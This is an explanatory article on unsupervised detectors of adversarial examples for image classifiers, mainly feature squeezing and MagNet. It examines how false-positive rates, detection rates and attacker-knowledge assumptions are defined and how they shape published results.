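# Unsupervised detection of adversarial examples and its false-positive rates

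## Adversarial examples, detectors and how their errors are counted

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Researchers had already studied such attacks on spam filters when, in 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that deep neural networks for recognising images were vulnerable too. Most early attempts to make networks resist these attacks failed soon after publication. Another approach leaves the network unchanged and adds a detector, which examines each input and flags those it judges adversarial. An unsupervised detector learns only from clean inputs, which nobody has tampered with, and flags inputs that look different from them. Some clean inputs also look unusual and get flagged, so a detection rate means little without knowing how many false alarms the detector raises.

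### What the attacker changes

Researchers have studied the problem most thoroughly in image classifiers. A classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each class. The softmax function produces these numbers, which add up to 1. The class with the largest number is the prediction, and that number is the classifier's confidence. A network with three classes might return 0.90 for cat, 0.07 for dog and 0.03 for truck.

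The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda, reproduced in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019). GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled the original correctly. After the attacker added a faint pattern of noise, it labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence, although a person would still see a panda.

In symbols, let x be the original image, y its correct label and x′ the altered image. The attacker wants the classifier to give x′ some label other than y, while the distance between x and x′ stays at or below a limit ε, the perturbation budget. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, and an untargeted attack accepts any. Papers measure the distance with one of these norms:

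- L0 is the number of pixels that changed, no matter by how much.
- L2 is the straight-line distance: square every change, add up the squares, take the root.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel value.

Digital images store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which papers often rescale to between 0 and 1. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 on the original scale.

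Six attacks recur throughout the evidence. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel value by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the classifier's error. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats this in smaller steps, and projected gradient descent (PGD) is BIM from a random starting point near the original. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that moves the image into another class, so its results are often only barely misclassified. The Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA) makes large changes to a few pixels. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) has a version for each norm, usually finds smaller changes than other attacks, and has a setting for how confidently the classifier must misclassify the result.

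In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) ran all of these attacks except PGD on 100 images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The CW and JSMA rows below show targeted attacks aimed at the next class in the list.

| Attack | Share of pixels changed | Largest change (0 to 1 scale) | L2 distance | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7% | 0.016 | 0.86 | 85% |
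| BIM | 99.3% | 0.008 | 0.37 | 95% |
| DeepFool | 99.5% | 0.028 | 0.24 | 73% |
| CW, L-infinity version | 99.0% | 0.012 | 0.45 | 98% |
| CW, L2 version | 76.8% | 0.034 | 0.29 | 98% |
| CW, L0 version | 1.9% | 0.650 | 2.10 | 98% |
| JSMA | 7.9% | 0.896 | 4.95 | 43% |

The same network's confidence averaged 92% on clean photographs. A check that only looked for low-confidence predictions would probably catch JSMA here but miss CW, whose wrong answers had higher confidence than the network's predictions on clean photographs. Xu and colleagues had tuned the attacks towards high confidence because a defender could easily reject low-confidence adversarial examples.

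### Detecting an attack and classifying through it

A robust classifier has to label the altered panda "panda". A detector's job looks easier, because the system may decline to answer. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, treats declining as an extra output, "reject". A classifier without this output is robust on an image x if it returns the right label y for x and for every altered version x′ within the budget. A system with it is robust on x if it returns y for x and either y or "reject" for every such x′. Rejecting a clean input counts as an error, because otherwise a system that rejected everything would qualify as robust.

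The value of a refusal depends on the application. Xu and colleagues give the examples of a drone that flies back to base when its classifier receives a suspicious input, and an online service that uses the flags to find and exclude malicious clients. A car that has to act on a road sign at once gains less. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) argues that a detector can be useful even alongside a robust classifier, because when the robust model and the ordinary one disagree, the operator would like to know whether an attack is the reason.

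### Why do without attack data?

Supervised detectors learn from both clean inputs and adversarial examples, which the defender generates with known attacks. The defender has to generate many of these examples, and the detector may learn little beyond the features of those particular attacks.

Aldahdooh and colleagues trained a detector on PGD examples, using statistics that differ between natural and manipulated images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it caught 100% of L-infinity PGD attacks but only 0.01% of JSMA attacks, which it had not been trained on. On SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, it caught 90% of JSMA attacks, so detectors don't always fail on unfamiliar attacks. It also caught 99.95% of the stronger L-infinity PGD attacks on SVHN, but only 0.48% of one set of PGD attacks whose budget limited the sum of all changes (the L1 norm). The detector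 flagged 0.54% of clean images, so it did no better than chance on that set of L1 attacks, even though it had been trained on PGD.

An unsupervised detector avoids this problem because the defender fits and calibrates it only on clean inputs. Its false-alarm rate is also the same for every attack. Two of the supervised detectors in the same comparison were trained separately for each attack, and one of them flagged 0% to 17% of clean inputs, depending on the attack it was trained on.

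The label "unsupervised" needs some care, however, because a detector calibrated only on clean data can still depend on attack data. Xu and colleagues calibrated their detector on clean images alone, but they chose its components by trying several combinations and keeping the one that did best across all their attacks. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), on models that handle images and text together, goes further. It sets its threshold on clean data but uses adversarial examples to pick the internal features that the detector reads. That makes the detector supervised, and the paper sensibly includes a "cross-attack" test, which picks features using one attack and tests the detector on another.

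### Scores, thresholds and the basic counts

Nearly every detector computes one score for each input and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. In feature squeezing, for instance, the score is the difference between the classifier's output on an image and its output on a copy with less detail. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms and more missed attacks.

Suppose a tester runs a detector on 1,000 clean images and 200 successful adversarial examples, with these (invented) results:

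| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful adversarial examples | 170 (true positives) | 30 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Clean inputs | 50 (false positives) | 950 (true negatives) | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags. A detector that flags 50 of 1,000 clean inputs has an FPR of 5%. The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of successful adversarial examples that the detector flags. If it flags 170 of 200, its detection rate is 85%, and the 30 it misses are false negatives.

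A detector can make either rate alone perfect by flagging everything or nothing, so researchers usually fix the FPR and report the detection rate at that setting. Xu and colleagues aimed for an FPR of at most 5% in 2017. *Learning to Verify* (2026) still calibrates to 5%, while the 2026 work on vision-language models uses a target of 2%.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures a detector's performance without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random clean input, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUC covers every threshold, including ones with too many false alarms to be usable, it can make a detector look better than it is in practice. The feature-squeezing detector had an AUC of 0.957 on CIFAR-10, but at a threshold where it flagged 4.9% of clean images, it missed 15% of the successful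 attacks.

Some papers also report precision, the share of flags that are real attacks. In the table, precision is 170 out of 220, or 77%, but it depends on the mix of inputs that the tester chose. The 2026 vision-language test uses equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, but *USAD* (2026) points out that when only 10 of 1,000 inputs are attacks, a 5% FPR produces about 50 false alarms.

The term "false positive" can also mislead readers. *GAT* (2019) treats clean inputs as the positives, so its false positives are adversarial examples that the detector accepted. A low false-positive rate in that paper means that the detector missed few attacks, and does not measure false alarms.

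### Two conventions that move the numbers

Attacks often fail, meaning that the classifier still labels the altered image correctly. A failed attack does no harm by itself, but flagging it can warn the operator that someone is trying. Xu and colleagues counted successful and failed attacks separately. On MNIST, their detector flagged 98% of successful adversarial examples and 20% of failed ones. Pooling the two groups in equal numbers would give a detection rate of 59%. They left failed attacks out of the AUC because they considered the correct output for them unclear.

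The effect of excluding failed attacks from the detection rate depends on how often attacks fail. At a stricter setting, with an FPR of 0.4%, feature squeezing caught 69% of all attempted attacks on MNIST and 79% of the successful ones. On CIFAR-10, where nearly all the attacks succeeded, excluding the failed ones changed the detection rate by one percentage point.

*MEAD* (2022) also discards failed attacks, but it attacks each image in several ways and counts the image as missed if any successful version gets past the detector. Under this stricter rule, a detector that caught 90% of each of five attacks would score only 59% if its misses were independent. The rule is closer to real conditions, because an attacker can try several methods and needs only one to work.

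The other convention concerns clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Detectors tend to flag these. *AdvCheck* (2023) tested detectors on misclassified CIFAR-10 images, some of them with simulated weather, and found that existing detectors flagged about 70% on average, and its own up to 97%. The paper presents this as a strength, which it is for an operator who wants to catch every mistake. But under the plain definition of the FPR, each flag on an untampered image is a false positive.

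*Utilizing Network Properties to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (2020) treats both adversarial examples and misclassified clean inputs as errors to detect, so flagging a misclassified clean input counts as a success. Under Tramèr's definition, that input counts as an error by the system whether or not it is flagged, because the system fails to return the right label either way.

Flagged natural mistakes add more to the false-positive rate (FPR) when the classifier is less accurate. If a detector flags 70% of the classifier's natural mistakes and the classifier is right on 95% of clean images, those flags alone add 3.5 percentage points to the FPR. The network that Xu and colleagues used for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was right about 68% of the time. At that accuracy, the same detector would add about 22 points. A defender who has committed to a 5% FPR must then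 raise the detection threshold, which causes the detector to miss more attacks.

Papers define adversarial inputs differently. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that many papers require the classifier to have labeled the original image correctly, but some require only that it label the altered image differently from the original.

### What the attacker knows

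A static attacker targets the classifier and does not know that a detector exists. An informed attacker, usually called "adaptive" in papers, knows about the detector and tries to fool the classifier and the detector at once. Aldahdooh and colleagues call these attackers "zero-knowledge" and "perfect-knowledge". They also describe an intermediate "limited-knowledge" attacker, who knows the type of detector but not its details or training data.

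The term "white-box" blurs this distinction. Wiyatno and colleagues' glossary defines it as complete access to the target model, which in many detector papers is the classifier alone. For example, the white-box tests of Aldahdooh and colleagues use a static attacker, who knows every weight in the classifier but nothing about the detector. Carlini and colleagues use the term for an attacker with full knowledge of the defended system, including the detector. Readers who see "robust to white-box attacks" have to check which attacker the paper tested.

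Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying only attackers who are unaware of the defence, and call a defence's success against them "an absolute bare-minimum". They reason from computer security, where nobody may assume that a defence's design will stay secret. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had tested detectors against unaware attackers in 2017 to show that some failed even against them, and later regretted not stating that purpose explicitly.

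An informed attacker must make the classifier give the wrong label and keep the detector's score below the threshold, both within the same budget. Xu and colleagues rightly call this a harder search than fooling the classifier alone. But an informed attacker can always use the static attack, so the detection rate against static attackers is at best an upper bound on the rate against informed ones. *Learning to Verify* reports tests against both kinds of attacker, and its informed attacks use each competing detector's own score to attack that detector directly.

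## Feature squeezing: comparing predictions before and after removing detail

A good classifier will usually still label a photograph of a cat "cat" after the image is slightly blurred or reduced to fewer colours. An adversarial example often depends on small, exact changes to pixel values, so the same treatment can undo the attack and change the classifier's prediction. Feature squeezing, which Xu and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2018, uses this difference to detect adversarial examples. It runs the classifier on the image and on one or more simplified copies, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. The method doesn't change the classifier, and the simplification steps need no training, but each copy requires an extra run of the classifier.

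### What each squeezer removes

Bit-depth reduction lowers the number of brightness levels from the usual 256, which take 8 bits to store. To reduce an image with values between 0 and 1 to i bits, the squeezer multiplies each value by 2^i − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by 2^i − 1. With one bit, values below 0.5 become 0 and the rest become 1. With five bits there are 32 levels, about 0.032 apart.

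Rounding works best when clean pixel values lie far from the rounding boundaries. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so one-bit rounding can remove even a large change, such as from 0.1 to 0.4. Pixel values in colour photographs are spread across the range. The L-infinity version of CW shifted CIFAR-10 pixels by at most 0.012. If values are evenly spread, a shift of that size crosses a five-bit boundary about 37% of the time, and rounding then enlarges it to 0.032. With four bits, it crosses a boundary only about 18% of the time, but the coarser rounding also distorts the picture more.

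Median smoothing slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. Xu and colleagues mostly use a 2×2 window and take the larger of the two middle values. Suppose a window holds 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.25, which gives a median of 0.24. If the attacker raises the 0.24 to 1.0, a jump that rounding can't remove, the median rises only to 0.25, so a change of 0.76 shrinks to 0.01. The filter is therefore well suited to countering JSMA and the L0 version of CW, which change a few pixels by a lot.

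Non-local means takes a small patch of the image, searches a wider area for similar patches, and averages them. Noise that varies from patch to patch tends to cancel out, while edges that the patches share survive. Xu and colleagues label each version with three numbers, so 13-3-2 means a 13×13 search area, 3×3 patches and a filter strength of 2. The method works well against faint changes spread over the whole image but does little against a few extreme pixels, probably because few other patches resemble one that contains such a pixel.

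The table shows how often the CIFAR-10 classifier gave the right label after each treatment. The CW columns are for attacks aimed at the next class in the list.

| Squeezer | FGSM | BIM | CW, L-infinity | CW, L2 | CW, L0 | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.84% |
| 5-bit colour | 17% | 13% | 12% | 40% | 0% | 94.55% |
| 4-bit colour | 21% | 29% | 69% | 84% | 7% | 93.11% |
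| 2×2 median | 38% | 56% | 84% | 87% | 88% | 89.29% |
| Non-local means (11-3-4) | 27% | 46% | 80% | 84% | 11% | 91.18% |

The median filter recovers the most labels under all five attacks, and it also does the most harm to clean images.

### From two predictions to one score

Let g(x) be the classifier's list of class probabilities for the image x. The score is

score(x) = ‖g(x) − g(squeeze(x))‖₁

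The L1 norm on the right adds up the absolute differences between the two lists, class by class. The score is 0 when the lists are identical. It reaches its maximum of 2 when the classifier assigns probability 1 to one class before squeezing and to a different class afterwards.

Take three pictures of cats and a classifier that knows cats, dogs and trucks. These probabilities are invented:

| Input | Original (cat, dog, truck) | Squeezed (cat, dog, truck) | Score |
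|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.88, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.04 |
| Fragile adversarial example | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.75 + 0.75 + 0 = 1.50 |
| Confidently misclassified example | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.03, 0.95, 0.02 | 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.06 |

Squeezing barely changes the prediction for the clean image. It changes the prediction for the fragile example back to "cat", which produces a high score. The prediction for the last example stays firmly "dog", so its score is almost as low as the clean image's. The detector misses this example because the score measures how stable a prediction is, and a wrong prediction can be stable too.

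Since a defender rarely knows which attack to expect, Xu and colleagues use several squeezers and keep the highest score:

joint score(x) = max(score with squeezer 1, score with squeezer 2, …)

The joint score is the maximum of the individual squeezers' scores, so it will be high if any one squeezer undoes the attack. But on a clean image, the maximum comes from whichever squeezer damages the image most, which can produce more false positives.

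To set the threshold, they computed joint scores for a set of clean images and chose a value that no more than 5% of the scores exceeded. On CIFAR-10 the threshold was 1.1402. With that threshold, the detector would flag the fragile example above and accept the other two inputs.

A simpler defence would classify the squeezed copy and ignore the original. Xu and colleagues advise against this, because an attacker could set every pixel to either 0.49 or 0.51. People would see a plain grey square, but one-bit rounding would turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chose. Comparing the two predictions makes this trick easy to detect.

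### The original results

Xu and colleagues took the first 100 images in each dataset that the classifier labelled correctly and attacked each of them in up to eleven ways. FGSM, BIM and DeepFool were untargeted. They ran JSMA and the three versions of CW twice each, aiming once at the next class in the list and once at the class the classifier rated least likely. They left out DeepFool on MNIST because its images were unrecognisable, and JSMA on ImageNet because it ran out of memory. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector.

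They then added an equal number of clean images and randomly split all the images into two halves, one for setting the threshold and one for measuring the results. Each attack's detection rate was therefore measured on about 50 images, and each FPR on roughly 450 to 550. In the table, the CW and JSMA rows again show the attacks aimed at the next class.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
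| Squeezers | 1-bit, 2×2 median | 5-bit, 2×2 median, non-local means (13-3-2) | 5-bit, 2×2 median, non-local means (11-3-4) |
| Threshold | 0.0029 | 1.1402 | 1.2128 |
| FPR | 3.98% | 4.93% | 8.33% |
| Detection rate, all attacks | 98.15% | 84.53% | 85.94% |
| FGSM | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | not tested | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| CW, L-infinity version | 100% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
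| CW, L2 version | 100% | 100% | 91.5% |
| CW, L0 version | 91.1% | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| JSMA | 100% | 83.7% | not tested |

The paper describes the false-positive rates as all near 5%, but the rate on ImageNet is 8.33%. With so few clean images, chance could account for part of the excess.

The overall detection rates depend heavily on the mix of attacks. Six of the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 were versions of CW, which the detector caught almost every time. It missed about four in five images made with FGSM, one of the oldest and simplest attacks. FGSM was also much faster, taking 0.02 seconds to make an image, while the L-infinity version of CW took 225 seconds.

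Xu and colleagues were surprised that their detector did poorly on FGSM and BIM. They suspected that these attacks make larger changes than CW, while their squeezers are suited to small ones. The distances they measured on CIFAR-10 support this for FGSM but not for BIM. BIM's changes were smaller than those of the L-infinity version of CW, both in L2 distance and in the largest change to any pixel, yet the detector caught 55% of BIM examples and 98% of the CW ones. This may be because BIM is untargeted. Any wrong class will do, including the easiest to reach, so a change of a given size may push the image further into that class.

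DeepFool poses a different problem because its examples are often only barely misclassified. Suppose an attack leaves "cat" at 0.48 and "dog" at 0.50. Even if squeezing restores complete certainty in "cat", the score is only 2 × (1 − 0.48) = 1.04, below the CIFAR-10 threshold. When squeezing only returns probability to the right class, that class must start below 0.43 for the score to exceed the threshold. Xu and colleagues tuned the other attacks towards high confidence, which made them easier to detect in this respect.

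### How lost accuracy turns into false positives

A threshold of 1.1402 is high on a scale with a maximum of 2. The median filter is the main cause, as its effect on clean accuracy shows.

The filter lowers the classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.84% to 89.29%, a loss of 5.55 percentage points. This loss is the share of images that the classifier gets right before squeezing and wrong afterwards, minus the share that goes from wrong to right. The filter therefore changes the predicted label of at least 5.55% of clean images.

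A detector that flagged every changed label would have an FPR of at least 5.55% from this filter alone. To stay at 5%, a detector that uses scores needs a threshold high enough to accept some clean images whose labels changed. That threshold also accepts adversarial examples whose predictions change by a similar amount after squeezing.

The drop in accuracy gives only a minimum for the share of clean images whose label changes. It leaves out images that go from one wrong label to another, and each image that goes from wrong to right cancels out one that goes from right to wrong. In *Feature-Filter*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) counted label changes directly on another CIFAR-10 classifier and found that the 2×2 median filter changed the label of 18% of clean images.

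An earlier test suggests that the classifier's quality also matters. In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) used the 2×2 median filter with a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on only 78.3% of clean images. The filter lowered this to 73.0%, a loss of 5.3 points, close to the loss for the better classifier. Yet the detector flagged 20.27% of clean images. They attributed this to the classifier, whose predictions were unstable for many clean images. The threshold of 0.7423 also played a part. It was much lower because they had chosen it to give the best accuracy on a mixture of clean and adversarial images.

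The single-squeezer results from the 2018 paper show how strongly the median filter affects the joint threshold on CIFAR-10. Each threshold below is set for a 5% false-positive rate.

| Squeezer | Threshold | Detection rate, all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1-bit colour | 1.9997 | 1.3% |
| 4-bit colour | 0.7930 | 44.6% |
| 5-bit colour | 0.3301 | 30.9% |
| 2×2 median | 1.1296 | 83.6% |
| 3×3 median | 1.9431 | 48.6% |
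| Non-local means (11-3-2) | 0.2770 | 48.4% |
| Non-local means (13-3-2) | 0.2910 | 49.0% |
| Joint: 5-bit, 2×2 median, non-local means (13-3-2) | 1.1402 | 84.5% |

One-bit colour ruins so many clean photographs that the threshold has to be almost the maximum score, and hardly any attack can exceed it. The joint detector's threshold of 1.1402 is set largely by the median filter, whose own threshold is 1.1296. The other two squeezers must exceed the same joint threshold to flag an image, although a score of 0.8 from either would already be rare for a clean image. Xu and colleagues suggest giving each squeezer its own threshold. Each threshold would then have to be somewhat higher than in the table, because three separate FPRs of 5% could add up to 15%.

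The table also shows how much Xu and colleagues gained by choosing squeezers by how well they detected attacks. They write that a lower threshold is always preferable because it makes the detector more sensitive. A defender who followed that advice using only clean images would have picked non-local means (11-3-2), which caught 48.4% of attacks, over the median filter, which caught 83.6%. They describe no separate set of attacks for checking the chosen combination, so the published detection rates are probably somewhat optimistic.

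### Comparing labels instead of probabilities

Some related detectors flag an image whenever squeezing changes its label, instead of computing a score, so they need no threshold. Their FPR depends on how strong the filter is and how robust the classifier is to it.

In *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) adjust the filter to each image. They found that a change large enough to fool a classifier on a colour photograph had no effect on a handwritten digit until they magnified the change at least 50 times. Simple images therefore need stronger filtering, and they can also tolerate it. Tests with fixed settings supported this. Reducing MNIST digits to two brightness levels detected 94% of FGSM attacks, while six levels detected only 7%. On ImageNet, 91% of flagged images were real attacks with six levels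 but only 58% with two, because two levels damaged so many clean photographs.

To measure how complex an image is, they use its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels at brightness level i, and the sum runs over all 256 levels. An image that is half pure black and half pure white has an entropy of 1, and an image that uses every level equally often has an entropy of 8. For colour images, they average the entropies of the red, green and blue channels. The entropy then decides the treatment:

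| Entropy | Brightness levels kept | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 2 | No |
| 4 to 5 | 4 | No |
| Above 5 | 6 | Yes |

The smoothing step averages each pixel with its neighbours in a cross-shaped window seven pixels wide and seven high. For each pixel, the filter then keeps the rounded value or the smoothed one, whichever is closer to the input.

In tests with FGSM, DeepFool and CW, the detector caught 95.00% of 21,673 successful adversarial examples and flagged 461 of 21,673 clean images, an FPR of 2.13%. Adding up the published counts by dataset gives an FPR of about 1% on MNIST and 6.9% on ImageNet. The overall rate is closer to the MNIST rate because about four in five of the clean images were MNIST digits. The clean total also includes many images more than once, because the originals were counted separately for each attack.

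The detector caught 95% to 97% of DeepFool examples on ImageNet, against 79% for feature squeezing. The classifiers differed, so the comparison is loose, but a rule based on labels should do better here because when squeezing pushes a barely misclassified image back across the decision boundary, the label changes even if the probabilities hardly move. The same sensitivity causes false positives on ambiguous clean images. Liang and colleagues show a picture of mixed fruit that the classifier labelled "pineapple" with only 19.55% confidence. Filtering changed the top label to "lemon", so the detector flagged the picture.

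This detector could not handle attacks that make large changes to a few pixels, and Liang and colleagues left them to future work. The filter's choice between rounded and smoothed values makes such attacks harder to remove. If an attacker turns a dark pixel white, the rounded value is nearly white and the smoothed value is much darker. The filter keeps whichever value is closer to the input, so the pixel stays nearly white.

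Liang and colleagues used FGSM examples to choose the entropy limits, the number of levels and the smoothing window, although they say their method needs no prior knowledge of attacks. They did not use DeepFool or CW examples to make those choices, so the results on these two attacks do show that the settings carry over to other attacks.

*Feature-Filter* removes fine detail by discarding an image's high frequencies. It uses the discrete cosine transform, as JPEG compression does, to rewrite the image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine texture. The filter keeps the lowest frequencies, up to a fraction α of the range in both height and width, so α = 0.5 keeps a quarter of the frequency values. It sets the rest to zero and converts the result back into an image. Liu and colleagues tested the detector against the L2 version of CW.

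| α | CIFAR-10 detection rate | CIFAR-10 FPR | ImageNet detection rate | ImageNet FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 97.0% | 1.2% | 72.0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.8% | 3.2% | 96.0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 98.2% | 5.8% | 98.0% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 97.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 2.0% |
| 0.50 | 96.2% | 34.0% | 100% | 10.0% |

A defender could choose α from clean images alone by removing as much detail as possible while keeping the FPR below 5%. Among the values that Liu and colleagues tried, this rule would give 0.85 for CIFAR-10 and 0.65 for ImageNet, and both catch at least 97% of the attacks. This works better than choosing feature squeezing's filters by their thresholds, although the evidence comes from a single type of attack. The ImageNet test was also small, with 50 adversarial examples and, judging by rates that move in steps of two percentage points, about 50 clean images. With no false positives among 50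 images, the true FPR could still be almost 6%.

Liu and colleagues added random noise to ImageNet pictures, keeping it too weak to change the classifier's label. At α = 0.95, the detector accepted every clean image but only about 80% of the noisy ones. With a looser comparison of the classifier's top five labels, it accepted 93% to 95% of the noisy images. Nobody had attacked these pictures, so the rejected ones would be false positives for an operator with a cheap camera or poor lighting.

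### Squeezing detectors from 2025 and 2026

Feature squeezing is still a common baseline. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) describes it as one of the best-established detectors that work by filtering images. *KoALA* (2025) and *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) report that its performance varied widely between attacks. Newer detectors still compare two versions of an input but change what they compare.

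*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) adapts the idea to CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. It blurs the image to remove the middle and high frequencies, then measures the cosine similarity between CLIP's internal representations of the original and blurred versions. These representations are vectors, and their cosine similarity is 1 when they point in the same direction. The similarity stays high for clean images but tends to drop for adversarial ones, so the detector flags an image when the similarity falls below a threshold. Because the detector compares representations, it doesn't need a fixed list of classes.

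*A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) replaces the filter with a second network meant to suppress adversarial changes. The method runs several noisy copies of the image through both this network and the deployed one, then measures how far apart the two networks' features are. The distance should be small for clean images and larger for adversarial ones.

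*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, October 2026) describes a detector that superficially resembles bit-depth reduction. It multiplies each pixel value by a power of ten and rounds the result up or down to a neighbouring prime number, depending on a secret key. With a factor of 100, for example, a value of 0.38 becomes 38 and then either 37 or 41. The detector compares the image's nearest neighbours among the rounded images with its nearest neighbours in the classifier's feature space, and a separate classifier uses the differences to decide whether the image is adversarial.

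The paper illustrates its theory with a factor of 10,000, at which this rounding is too fine to remove detail from an ordinary 8-bit image. Consecutive primes in that range are at most 36 apart, or 0.0036 on the original scale, while the image's levels are 0.0039 apart, so no two levels merge. Kaul and colleagues' detector relies instead on the mismatch between the two sets of neighbours. It classified 97.8% of inputs correctly in the PGD test on CIFAR-10, but only 85.7% when the attack was a Gaussian blur, which disturbs both sets in similar ways.

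Ordinary image handling, such as JPEG compression, can trigger detectors of this kind. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector for adversarial attacks on classifiers that distinguish real pictures from AI-generated fakes. The researchers measured how far the outputs of several such classifiers shifted when an image was altered, and trained the detector on 24 of these shifts. It separated clean from adversarial images well in a pilot test. But when they re-saved real photographs as JPEGs at moderate quality, the shifts closely resembled those of adversarial examples, with a cosine similarity above 0.92. At low quality, a false positive was almost certain. The researchers abandoned this signal and turned to the classifier's internal features.

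## Denoisers: measuring how far an input is from clean data

A denoiser learns from clean data what ordinary inputs look like, so it can remove noise and keep real detail, whereas a squeezer simplifies every image in the same way. Images that look like digits or photographs fill only a tiny region of the space of possible pixel grids, and adversarial changes are thought to push an image slightly out of that region. A denoiser should therefore return a clean image almost unchanged and alter an adversarial one more. A detector can measure the size of the alteration or check whether it changes the classifier's prediction, as feature squeezing does. Other detectors in this family skip the denoising and use a generative model to estimate how probable the input is.

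### MagNet: reconstructing the input

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce their input. An encoder turns an image into an internal code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from that code. Training minimises the squared difference between clean images and their reconstructions. For CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen added faint random noise (standard deviation 0.025) to the training images so that the autoencoder would learn to remove it.

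Writing ae(x) for the reconstruction of x, the first detector's score is the reconstruction error:

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖

The norm can be L1 or L2, and L2 gives large errors more weight.

This score misses adversarial examples that the autoencoder reproduces closely. Meng and Chen noticed that even a small repair can change the classifier's output a lot, so their second detector compares the class probabilities P for the input with the probabilities Q for its reconstruction. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

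JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = ½(P + Q) and KL(P, M) = Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ)

The divergence is 0 when the two lists are identical and grows the more they differ. The method works like feature squeezing, except that the squeezer is learned.

When a classifier is very confident, its probabilities can stay almost the same even though reconstruction has changed its raw outputs. In an invented example with only two classes, the raw output for "dog" might exceed the one for "cat" by 10 before reconstruction and by 6 afterwards. Softmax turns these gaps into probabilities of 99.995% and 99.75% for "dog". Meng and Chen therefore divide the raw outputs by a "temperature" before applying softmax. At a temperature of 10, the probabilities become 73% and 65%, and the difference is easy to see.

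Reconstruction error is computed without the classifier, so it can reveal an attack on any model, whereas a score based on predictions depends on which model makes them. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* used a 3×3 median filter as the cleaning step and measured how much a classifier's output changed. The change separated attacked images from clean ones well on the classifier that the attacker had targeted, but not on other classifiers.

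MagNet sets each detector's threshold on held-out clean images. On MNIST, two reconstruction-error detectors may each flag at most 0.1% of these images. On CIFAR-10, the limit is 0.5% for one reconstruction-error detector and 1% for each of two divergence detectors, with temperatures of 10 and 40. MagNet flags an image if any detector does, so its combined false-positive rate on the held-out CIFAR-10 images can reach 2.5%.

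### Why MagNet's results are not detection rates

Images that the detectors don't flag go through one more autoencoder, the "reformer", and the classifier labels the reformer's output. Meng and Chen count an adversarial example as handled correctly if MagNet either flags it or gives it the right label. Suppose the detectors flag 30 of 100 attacks, and the classifier correctly labels 60 of the other 70 after the reformer processes them. MagNet then scores 90%, but its detection rate is 30%, and the operator gets no warning about the 60 repaired images.

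The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for untargeted attacks by static attackers. BIM also has an L2 version, which limits the total L2 distance instead of the change to each pixel.

| Attack | Right label without MagNet | Flagged or right label with MagNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 0.025 | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| BIM, L-infinity budget 0.010 | 28.6% | 96.0% |
| BIM, L2 budget 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
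| BIM, L2 budget 0.50 | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepFool | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| CW, L2 version | 0% | 93.7% |
| CW, L-infinity version | 0% | 83.0% |
| CW, L0 version | 0% | 77.5% |

These percentages also include attacks that failed. On MNIST, MagNet scored 100% against the weakest FGSM attack, but the unprotected classifier already labelled 96.8% of those images correctly.

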